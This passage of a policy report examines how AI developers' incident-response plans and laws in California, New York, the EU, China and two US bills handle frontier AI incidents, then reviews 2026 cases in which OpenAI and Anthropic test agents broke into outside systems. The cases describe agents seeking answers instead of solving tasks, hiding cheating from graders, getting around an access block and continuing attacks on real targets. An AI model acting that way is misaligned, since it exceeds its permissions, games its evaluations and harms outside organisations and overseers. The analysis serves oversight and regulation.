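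Only one criterion directly covers whether a company has defined escalation procedures for incidents. It makes up a quarter of the decision-making score, which is a quarter of the governance score, which is a quarter of the total. A company with nothing on incidents could therefore write a perfect procedure and raise its overall score by only about 1.6 percentage points (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25).

The order changes considerably on that criterion. NVIDIA, which scored only 16 per cent overall, scored 75 per cent, partly because it promises regular drills to test its emergency plans. OpenAI and xAI scored 50 per cent. Anthropic's score is unclear because the study gives 50 per cent in its text and 75 per cent in its detailed results. Meta scored 10 per cent for an earlier version that did not yet include its two sentences on incident response, and Google DeepMind scored zero.

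A few other criteria are relevant to response. Nine of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less on whether they look for new kinds of risk after release. Anthropic scored 90 per cent on whether it shares information with governments and competitors, while OpenAI scored 10 per cent.

Stelling and colleagues assessed only the frameworks, so a company with good procedures but a short document would get a low score. They argue that companies ought to publish these practices anyway, and that a low score therefore means the framework probably describes inadequate risk management. That is a fair criticism of the document, but readers can't learn from the score how quickly the company could isolate a model.

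The study could also overrate developers' plans. xAI had committed to publishing test results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on its testing. The study gives credit for the presence of a commitment and does not judge whether the promised process is any good, so a plan as confident as BP's might have scored quite well.

The scoring also involves judgement, for instance about whether a company has addressed a criterion "partially" (25 per cent) or "moderately" (50 per cent). Four researchers worked on the scores and published their reasons, so readers can check them. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third. The study discloses this, but it is a good reason not to make much of small differences in rank.

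### Promises that change

Developers can rewrite their frameworks whenever they like, and several of their changes affect incident response. In a February 2025 draft of its framework, xAI committed to notify law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency, but in the August version it said it "may" do so. When Google DeepMind updated its framework in 2025, it removed the names of three internal councils that oversaw the policy. It also replaced a list of things to monitor, including attempts at misuse, with the general phrase "post-market monitoring". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, though they note that a company may improve its internal practice while shortening the public text.

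Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when version 3 of its policy dropped the company's commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic explained its reasons at length, so outsiders can argue with the decision, but they can no longer hold the company to the old promise.

Meta's April 2026 revision is harder to classify because more models may reach the "critical" threshold, but the consequences are milder. Under the old version, a model reached that threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Now it can also do so if its continued development could "substantially contribute" to one. The rule for critical models changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the rule for high-risk models changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The revision also added loss of control, named the responsible executives and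 introduced the section on incident response. Meta lists these changes in a change log at the end of the document.

A response plan should change after every serious incident and most drills, so a rule that made revisions difficult would do harm. A required log of dated changes and the reasons for them would take a developer very little effort, and it would let a regulator see whether the developer had removed an action because it didn't work or because it was inconvenient.

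## What do AI laws and bills specify, and what do they leave to developers?

California already requires something close to that log. Under SB 53, its law on frontier AI, a large developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law does not give the state authority to judge whether the change was a good one. Most AI laws so far similarly define which incidents a company must report and by when, but let the company decide how to respond. Two bills before the US Congress would give officials a bigger part in the response, but both were still in committee at the end of November 2026.

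### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heavier duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how they identify and respond to "critical safety incidents". The law leaves the response itself to them but defines four kinds of incident:

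- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes to or theft of the weights, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

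The developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering an incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

Only the last of the four definitions can apply before anyone is harmed. Stealing a copy of a model and running it quietly does not count as a reportable incident, although other developers would benefit most from a warning at that point.

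New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's approach, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours. It also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, to oversee developers. The office can make rules, so New York can specify more later without passing another law.

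Illinois' SB 315 is the third of these laws and the only one that requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). An auditor can check whether a company followed its plan even if the company wrote the entire plan itself.

Even a bill that lets developers write their own safety plans can meet strong opposition. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to write and publish such plans and to report incidents within 15 days. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House told the state senate's majority leader in February 2026 that it considered the bill "unfixable", and the bill died in the senate.

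### Europe's named risks

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models, and report serious incidents without undue delay. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains in much more detail how companies can meet these duties.

The code names four risks every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks their models might create. For each risk, each signatory writes its own scenarios, decides how many to write and how detailed they should be, and sets the criteria for deciding how much risk is acceptable.

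Unlike the EPA's chemical rule, the code specifies no worst case with fixed assumptions, so two companies can both cover loss of control with very different scenarios.

The code similarly has each signatory state which attackers its security is meant to stop. These must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a government. Whether a signatory also prepares for a foreign intelligence service depends on whether it expects an attack from one. In US nuclear security, by contrast, the NRC describes the attackers that security must stop.

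The code is more specific about reporting. The deadline for a first report depends on the harm and is counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Harm | First report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

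The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must describe what the company has done or plans to do in response, so officials at the European Commission's AI Office can at least learn how companies respond in practice.

Signing the code is voluntary. A signatory can use it to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act, but signing is not conclusive proof. A company that refuses to sign has the same duties and must show in some other way that it meets them. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Breaking a promise in the code is not itself an offence, but it may show that a company has broken the Act. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking the Act, up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever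 is higher.

### China's emergency plan

China's national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, lists AI safety among the risks that the authorities must prepare for. The plan mainly covers the government's own preparations, and companies' duties come from other rules.

Some of those rules prescribe actions. Under China's 2023 measures on generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model through further training or similar steps, and report to the authorities. Since November 2025, China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents have required network operators to report the more serious ones within four hours, or within one hour if they run critical infrastructure. A national standards committee has also published non-binding guidance on emergency response for generative AI services.

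These deadlines are far shorter than those in California or Europe. But the prescribed actions are designed for illegal content, which a provider can find and delete. They would do little against a thief who has copied the weights or a model that is evading its monitors.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed US proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced with four colleagues on 23 July. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a much longer draft they had released in June.

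Like SB 53, the bill would require large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers incident response. It would also create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for these frameworks and would review them at least once a year. These requirements would have to address every topic the bill lists, including how a developer identifies and responds to a critical safety incident.

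The "minimum requirements" that the Under Secretary could set might be a few headings, or they might include a drill every six months and an officer who can stop a model at night. The wording does not seem to rule out a standard event that every developer must plan for, but it doesn't require one, and the list of topics does not include exercises. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the rulemaking power as "narrow", which suggests that the sponsors did not expect an official to write companies' plans.

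The bill is only slightly more specific about roles. Each large developer would have to give the government three points of contact. The first would be responsible for receiving inquiries but might have no authority to restrict a model.

The bill also sets a broad objective for the largest developers it covers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They must achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Small changes in the estimates can change the result. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model will bring $20 billion in benefits and might cause a $1 trillion disaster. A 1 per cent chance of disaster gives an expected loss of $10 billion, so the model passes, but a 3 per cent chance gives an expected loss of $30 billion, so it fails.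 Nobody can currently measure the chance of such a disaster well enough to tell 1 per cent from 3 per cent.

Independent verification organisations, which the Under Secretary would license, would judge whether these developers met the objective. They would report at least every six months, and the bill sets a timetable for what follows:

1. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will carry out any corrections that the verifier recommends.
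2. The verifier has seven days to give its opinion on whether those steps are enough.
3. The developer sends the government a report that includes this opinion, within 30 days of receiving the original assessment.

A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment after an incident. Every large developer would need a separate annual audit of whether it had followed its own framework. The verifier's assessment would also test whether the framework is good enough, which PHMSA failed to check for Enbridge's plan.

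Each verifier would propose its own methods and measurements when it applied for a licence. This would delegate much of the technical judgement to private organisations, but the Under Secretary would still need staff who could judge those methods.

The FRONTIER Act would involve the government directly in the response only in an emergency. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could cover the whole model or only certain users, purposes or means of access. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only with a new finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, so that a temporary block would not continue just because nobody had decided when to end it.

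A developer would have ten days to request a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. A developer that used its full ten days could therefore wait 40 days for a decision on an order that lasts 45. Except for constitutional claims, the courts could not review the order until the Secretary had issued a final one. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

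### The AI Kill Switch Act

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to keep the technical means to stop their models, but not to write a framework. The bill is by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican.

The bill applies to systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write a rule requiring these companies to be able to do four things:

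- stop the system from producing outputs
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the department considers risky
- shut the system down

In writing the rule, the department would have to consider a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", a phrase that echoes O'Brien and colleagues' 2023 proposal. The measures are also similar, and include slowing the system, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving customers who depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The department would also have to consider whether a measure might disrupt critical infrastructure. It would only have to consider the framework and this risk, so the final rule might require just the four basic abilities.

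The bill would give companies 15 days to report four kinds of incidents that happen outside structured testing: interference with a lawful instruction to shut down; unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage; concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; and a "loss-of-control scenario".

The definition of a loss-of-control scenario is very broad. It covers a system that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, and gives a few examples, such as a system gaining access to its own weights. Read literally, it could include a coding assistant that deletes a test it can't make its program pass. A regulator that received thousands of such reports might miss the important one, so the Frontier Model Forum's complaint about broad definitions is partly justified here. The threshold of ten deaths is clear but is reached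 very late.

After a covered incident, and after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the department could order a company to take proportionate action. The company would have to preserve the weights and its records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then have to verify compliance through an audit, inspection or similar check. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department did not reply within five days, the request would be denied. Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

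The Kill Switch Act specifies the abilities it requires more clearly than the other laws or bills do, but its text doesn't require anyone to test them before an emergency. A shutdown control that works on an idle system might fail when thousands of customers are using the system, or might also shut down a hospital's software. The department would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a system down, twice as long as it would have for the binding rule.

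The two bills would work better together. The FRONTIER Act would allow orders aimed at categories of people. A company may be unable to carry out such an order without suspending the model for everyone, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026. If companies had to build and maintain partial controls, officials could issue more precise orders. The Kill Switch Act would at least lead the department to consider such a requirement.

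### A theft and a jailbreak

Suppose a developer's staff discover at nine on a Monday morning that somebody has copied a model's weights. Nobody has been hurt.

In California, the company would not yet have to report the theft as a critical safety incident. If it had signed the European code, it would have until Saturday to report. The FRONTIER Act counts any unauthorised access to weights as a critical safety incident, with or without injuries, so the deadline would be nine on Thursday morning. Under the Kill Switch Act, the company would probably have nothing to report, because the Act's list of reportable incidents includes a model taking its own weights but not a person stealing them.

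In the hypothetical case at the beginning, a researcher reports a working method for bypassing a model's biology safeguards. California law and the FRONTIER Act would treat this as a critical safety incident only if catastrophic harm followed, and the European definition of a serious incident also requires harm. Under the Kill Switch Act, lawyers could argue over whether the model was pursuing an unintended goal. None of the four laws and bills clearly requires a report of this failure, which is one of the most likely, even though an early report could help other developers check their own safeguards.

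The drawback of a wider definition is that it would cover many trivial jailbreaks. To identify the dangerous jailbreaks, a regulator would need something like Anthropic's draft severity scale, extended beyond cybersecurity.

The table compares who decides what. It omits Illinois, whose law matters here mainly for its audits.

| Regime | Events | Objectives | Actions | Reporting deadline | Review |
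|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | | | | | |
| California, SB 53 | Law defines reportable incidents; developer chooses what to plan for | Developer | Developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Attorney general can sue; no required audit |
| EU, AI Act and code | Code names four risks; developer writes scenarios | Developer | Developer | 2 to 15 days | AI Office; outside evaluators in most cases |
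| China, AI and cybersecurity rules | Government | Government, for illegal content | Government, for illegal content | 1 to 4 hours for serious cybersecurity incidents | Government |
| **Enacted, in force from January 2027** | | | | | |
| New York, RAISE Act | Largely as in California | Developer | Developer | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| **Proposed** | | | | | |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill defines reportable incidents; official could add minimum requirements | Bill sets a general one for the largest developers | Developer; Commerce Secretary in an emergency | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Annual audit; licensed verifiers for the largest developers |
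| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill lists covered incidents | Government: ability to stop a system | Developer; Homeland Security after an incident | 15 days | Homeland Security checks that companies obeyed its orders |

The US and European texts are most precise about reporting deadlines, but none of them sets a maximum time to contain an incident. A company could take a month to stop a misbehaving model and still meet every reporting deadline.

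### Whether states may ask for more

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors wanted one national standard to prevent what *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026) called a patchwork. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The summary from Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets.

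Incident response is not one of the three areas, so a state could argue that it may still require developers to hold drills or keep a working shutdown control, as long as it doesn't require them to publish anything, submit to an audit or file a report. But the state would have trouble enforcing a drill requirement if it couldn't ask for the results.

On 19 November Trahan released a revised summary that would replace the ban with a federal minimum. State laws that protect the public more than the federal law would remain in force, and the federal law would override weaker ones. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the full text was still unreleased. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add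 audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

A floor can be hard to apply. A state might require a report on any serious jailbreak within 15 days. That deadline is longer than the federal 72 hours, but the state law would cover events that the federal definition leaves out. Someone would have to decide whether the state law as a whole is more protective, or compare the two laws one duty at a time.

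The bill remained in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The Kill Switch Act was in the Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted the House to pass it before the new Congress meets in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The same article questioned whether the act would cover the July breach of Hugging Face, which began in a test.

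Bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump can still veto legislation. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a forecast by the law firm Crowell & Moring, identifies openings for bipartisan bills but describes their scope and timing as uncertain.

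### What the parties have asked for

Public debate is mostly about who should check developers and whether states may do so, and much less about which events a plan should cover.

Developers have generally accepted outside checks. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic and Microsoft have suggested similar arrangements for outside evaluators, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). In September the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an accord with Trump that relies on internal and external auditors. The accord is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported. Both the bill and the accord let each company write its own response, and companies are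 free to leave the accord. OpenAI's support for the bill is the more significant concession because the bill includes fines and emergency orders.

The wider technology industry has focused on making rules consistent. At a panel in December, Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association asked for a national approach that companies could follow in all 50 states. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his argument that conflicting rules would burden smaller businesses most. This concern is fair for AI rules in general but weaker for the frontier laws, because they mostly apply to companies that can afford to train the largest models.

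Safety groups disagree about how much to trust developers' judgement. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the FRONTIER Act leaves the decision to release a dangerous model to a company with a strong incentive to release it. The group credits the bill with letting the government halt a release afterwards. The licensed verifiers would weaken the objection somewhat for the largest developers, but a verifier could only recommend corrections and refer an imminent danger to the Secretary, not stop a release itself.

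Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, doubts that outside testers can change how companies behave unless other tools support them. An auditor reviewing a response plan, for instance, may find that nobody is on call at weekends but have no power to make the company hire anyone.

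Others support federal rules but object to the proposed limits on state law. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because of those limits. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on LessWrong, found the July bill's limits narrower but warned that if a court struck down the federal disclosure duties, the ban on state laws could survive, leaving developers with fewer duties than before. The essay proposed adding one sentence to tie the ban to those duties.

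The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, has no protections for whistleblowers, although the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists them among the June draft's main provisions on frontier models. A separate bill would add these protections. Their omission could matter more than some of the reporting deadlines, because an employee may be the first person to know that the response team named in a plan does not exist.

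Legislators do not divide neatly by party. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican behind HB 286, wants states to keep their powers over matters such as children's safety and fraud, but would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. He objected to the three-year limit on state laws in the June draft because three years is "a lifetime in AI". Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and third-party audits, and that Congress could act quickly on those.

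The clearest demands for government power over incident response come from Lieu and Moran and from the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders. Lau and colleagues report that the group wants mandatory incident reporting and government authority to halt the release of catastrophically risky models. Neither proposal would have officials describe in advance the theft, jailbreak or escape scenarios every developer must prepare for.

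## How did developers' plans perform in the incidents of 2026?

Between April and July 2026, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of at least five organisations. The models were working on tests or research tasks for their developers, and neither company meant them to attack real targets. Developers have published very little of their response plans, so the best evidence of how well they had prepared is how long they took to notice the break-ins, stop the models and tell the people affected.

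The dates in the table come mainly from three accounts. OpenAI published a technical report on the breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers break-ins at three unnamed organisations. Information Age compiled a timeline of the breach of a web portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The timeline is based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

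| Step | Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Medicare portal (OpenAI) | Three organisations (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 11 to 13 July | 19 June | From April |
| Developer detects it | Alarm on 19 July, link to Hugging Face on 20 July | By 12 August | 23 to 24 July |
| Containment | Begins 20 July | Portal offline on 15 September | All cyber tests stopped on 23 July |
| Notice to victim | 20 July | 10 September | 27 July; two of the three reached |
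| Notice to government | None mentioned | The victim was a government agency; prime minister's office told on 19 September | None mentioned |
| Publication | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | Australian government on 24 September | 30 July |

"None mentioned" means that the company's account doesn't refer to any notice, which does not prove that there was none.

### Three warnings before the Hugging Face breach

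OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, with the usual safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not intend to release. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may have been impossible. The agents looked for the answers instead of solving the tasks, and guessed that Hugging Face might have them. A Hugging Face employee who worked on its technical review told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agent still gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's production systems, and agents downloaded four private code repositories.

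OpenAI had at least three earlier signs of trouble. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about activity in the research network. On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and found the message board, but advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

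A third, more obvious sign came on 4 July, when an internal software service crashed. Staff discovered the next day that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the vulnerabilities it had found. But the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board that their on-call staff had found eight days earlier. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July agents reached the public internet again.

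Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Hugging Face itself found the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. The alarm on 19 July concerned separate agent activity inside OpenAI's network. Staff investigating it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. On 20 July the two companies compared their findings and realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

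OpenAI responded quickly from then on. It blocked ExploitGym from running, cut most of the research environment's internet access, and made the incident public the next day. But it is hard to say exactly when OpenAI had contained the incident. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down everything running on that family of research models. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model responsible, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family. A regulator that set a time limit for containment would have to specify which of these dates counts.

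The time limit would also have to be short, because a company could meet a 24-hour deadline and still be too late. Once the agents could run code on a single Hugging Face machine, they needed less than 13 hours to gain high-level access to several groups of machines.

OpenAI has since set itself much tighter limits. It now uses software to check the models' written reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers. It estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate when it already knew what to look for.

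The 30-minute rule closely resembles the ten-minute rule that Enbridge's staff got used to exceeding. OpenAI's staff will be under similar pressure, because pausing a large training run is expensive and most alarms will probably turn out to be harmless.

### Anthropic's search

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests and began looking for similar incidents. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and by Friday 24 July it had identified three break-ins. It notified the affected organisations on Monday 27 July. Neither of the two it reached had noticed the break-in.

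The search took two days, which is quick for its size, but the earliest break-ins dated from April and had gone unnoticed for roughly three months. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, Mythos 5 put malicious code online, and it ran on 15 outside systems before the hosting site automatically removed it after about an hour. In the third, an internal research model stopped its own attack when it concluded that the target was real. Nobody at Anthropic knew about the three incidents while they were happening, so nobody there stepped in.

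Anthropic may have needed the weekend between discovery and notice to work out whom to contact, but a company whose credentials had been stolen would have wanted a call on Friday night.

Anthropic attributes the break-ins to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment. Claude's instructions wrongly stated that it had no internet access. Anthropic says that checking the connections beforehand and monitoring the tests live would have helped expose the problem sooner. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. This is mostly fair, but in all four of its runs Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the target was real and continued anyway.

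Anthropic promised more continuous monitoring of test records, better investigation tools and stricter checks on its suppliers. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, also lists a temporary halt in training, tighter security and a reorganisation. These changes should help Anthropic prevent and detect incidents, but they don't establish who has to call a victim at the weekend.

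### An email to a public mailbox

The Medicare breach did the least damage, as far as is known, and had by far the slowest response. An OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when the Medicare statistics portal blocked its access to some information. The agent got around the block and read aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records.

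Press reports differ slightly from the tabled documents on the dates. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) puts the breach on 18 June, while the documents put it between about four and five in the morning on 19 June, Australian eastern time. Both are right, because it was still 18 June in San Francisco. The press generally says that OpenAI discovered the breach in August. The documents show only that its security team had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs, so OpenAI may have discovered it somewhat earlier.

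OpenAI then took at least 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. At 2.42 am on 10 September, it emailed a mailbox for security tips from the public at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Companies do need to check such findings, but a short preliminary warning in August would have let the agency close the portal a month sooner.

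The company also had better ways to reach the government. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice. Nothing published shows that Altman knew about the breach when they met. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that another OpenAI executive, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in early October and described new internal measures.

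The Australian government was slow as well:

1. Services Australia's security staff first saw the email at 2.12 pm on 11 September, nearly 36 hours after it arrived, in a daily check of the mailbox.
2. They began to test the claim on Monday 14 September, after the weekend.
3. On 15 September they confirmed that the portal had a flaw, rated the incident "low" in impact, informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, and took the portal offline at 6 pm.
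4. On 17 September the agency's head of information security briefed senior advisers to the minister responsible, Katy Gallagher.
5. On 19 September the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute finally heard of the breach.

The AI Safety Institute learned of the problem partly because one of Gallagher's staff thought to ask whether the agency had involved it. The head of information security replied that his team had concentrated on verifying and fixing the problem. That is a sensible priority for technical staff, so a plan should assign someone else to notify other agencies.

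OpenAI was responsible for 83 of the 92 days between the breach and the call to the prime minister's office. The government's nine-day delay did little harm because the agent had finished long before. But a warning about an attack still in progress could have waited in the same mailbox for a day and a half, almost three times as long as the agents needed at Hugging Face.

Officials also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they did. The company had just disclosed six other incidents, and said it would publish others within six business days if they were ready, or within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. On 18 September the agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish without mutual agreement. The portal was already offline, so secrecy protected it less, and a government that delays an announcement may also delay other companies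 in discovering their own incidents. In July, OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own records, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach through a review it began after the same incident.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September and ordered a rapid review. The *Terms of Reference* from his department, PM&C, asked whether AI companies should have to notify and cooperate with the government, and whether the government's own reporting and escalation arrangements were good enough. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. The third asks it to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would cover misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Companies that report promptly would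 probably get some protection from penalties, and the government would consider making it a crime to fail to prevent harm by a model.

EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no duty and set no start date. The government plans to legislate in 2027. It has not published the review's findings, so outsiders can't learn what the review concluded about the mailbox.

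### Had anyone planned for these events?

OpenAI had partly anticipated the Hugging Face breach. It designed the controls on its test environment on the assumption that a model might try to make unauthorised internet connections. It did not plan for large numbers of agents sharing what they had learned, which it describes as unexpected.

The company also had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, but has not published it. The on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June may have followed that plan, ignored it or found nothing in it that applied. Each of these failures would need a different remedy, and only someone who had read the plan could tell which one occurred. OpenAI is now adding a section on misaligned models, with severity levels that trigger a response and clearer rules on who may pause a system, notify victims or approve a restart. This suggests that the old version was vague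 on these points, if it covered them at all.

A regulator could have listed "a model under test gets onto the internet" as an incident without special foresight, since the European code of practice already names loss of control. But listing the event would not have been enough to help on 27 June, when staff had already found much of the problem. They needed a trigger that required them to stop the test, or at least to tell someone senior.

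Anthropic doesn't seem to have planned for its incidents. It now says a test environment with only fictional targets can look low-risk, and neither it nor Irregular knew the environment was connected to the internet. A regulator's list might have missed this too, because a model that attacks what it takes to be its assigned target doesn't obviously count as out of control.

The Medicare breach was the least predictable of the three, because the task was harmless and OpenAI had deliberately given the agent internet access. A list of events to plan for that was built around dangerous capabilities or catastrophic harm would probably have left it out. All three cases would fit an event defined by its result, such as "one of your models has broken into another organisation's systems, and you learn of it weeks later". US nuclear plants similarly prepare for a total loss of power, whatever the cause.

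Three cases from two companies are a narrow basis for judging anybody's plans. The companies found and disclosed these incidents themselves, and they may have missed others. None of the three involved a thief, a malicious customer or a model that resisted being shut down, so they don't show how well a developer would handle those. They also can't show that a regulator's plan would have worked better, because neither company was following one. The companies also wrote most of the record. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, independently reviewed the models' behaviour for OpenAI, but the account of what staff decided on 27 June is OpenAI's own.

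### Would the law have counted these incidents?

California's SB 53 was already in force when these incidents happened. Nobody died or was injured, and nothing suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion, so three of the law's four definitions of a critical safety incident don't apply. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tampered with their outputs to hide cheating from the software that graded them, though there was little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers. A lawyer could argue either way about whether this meets the fourth definition.

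The table gives a reading of each definition. No court or regulator has ruled on any of them.

| Incident | California, SB 53 | European code of practice | AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
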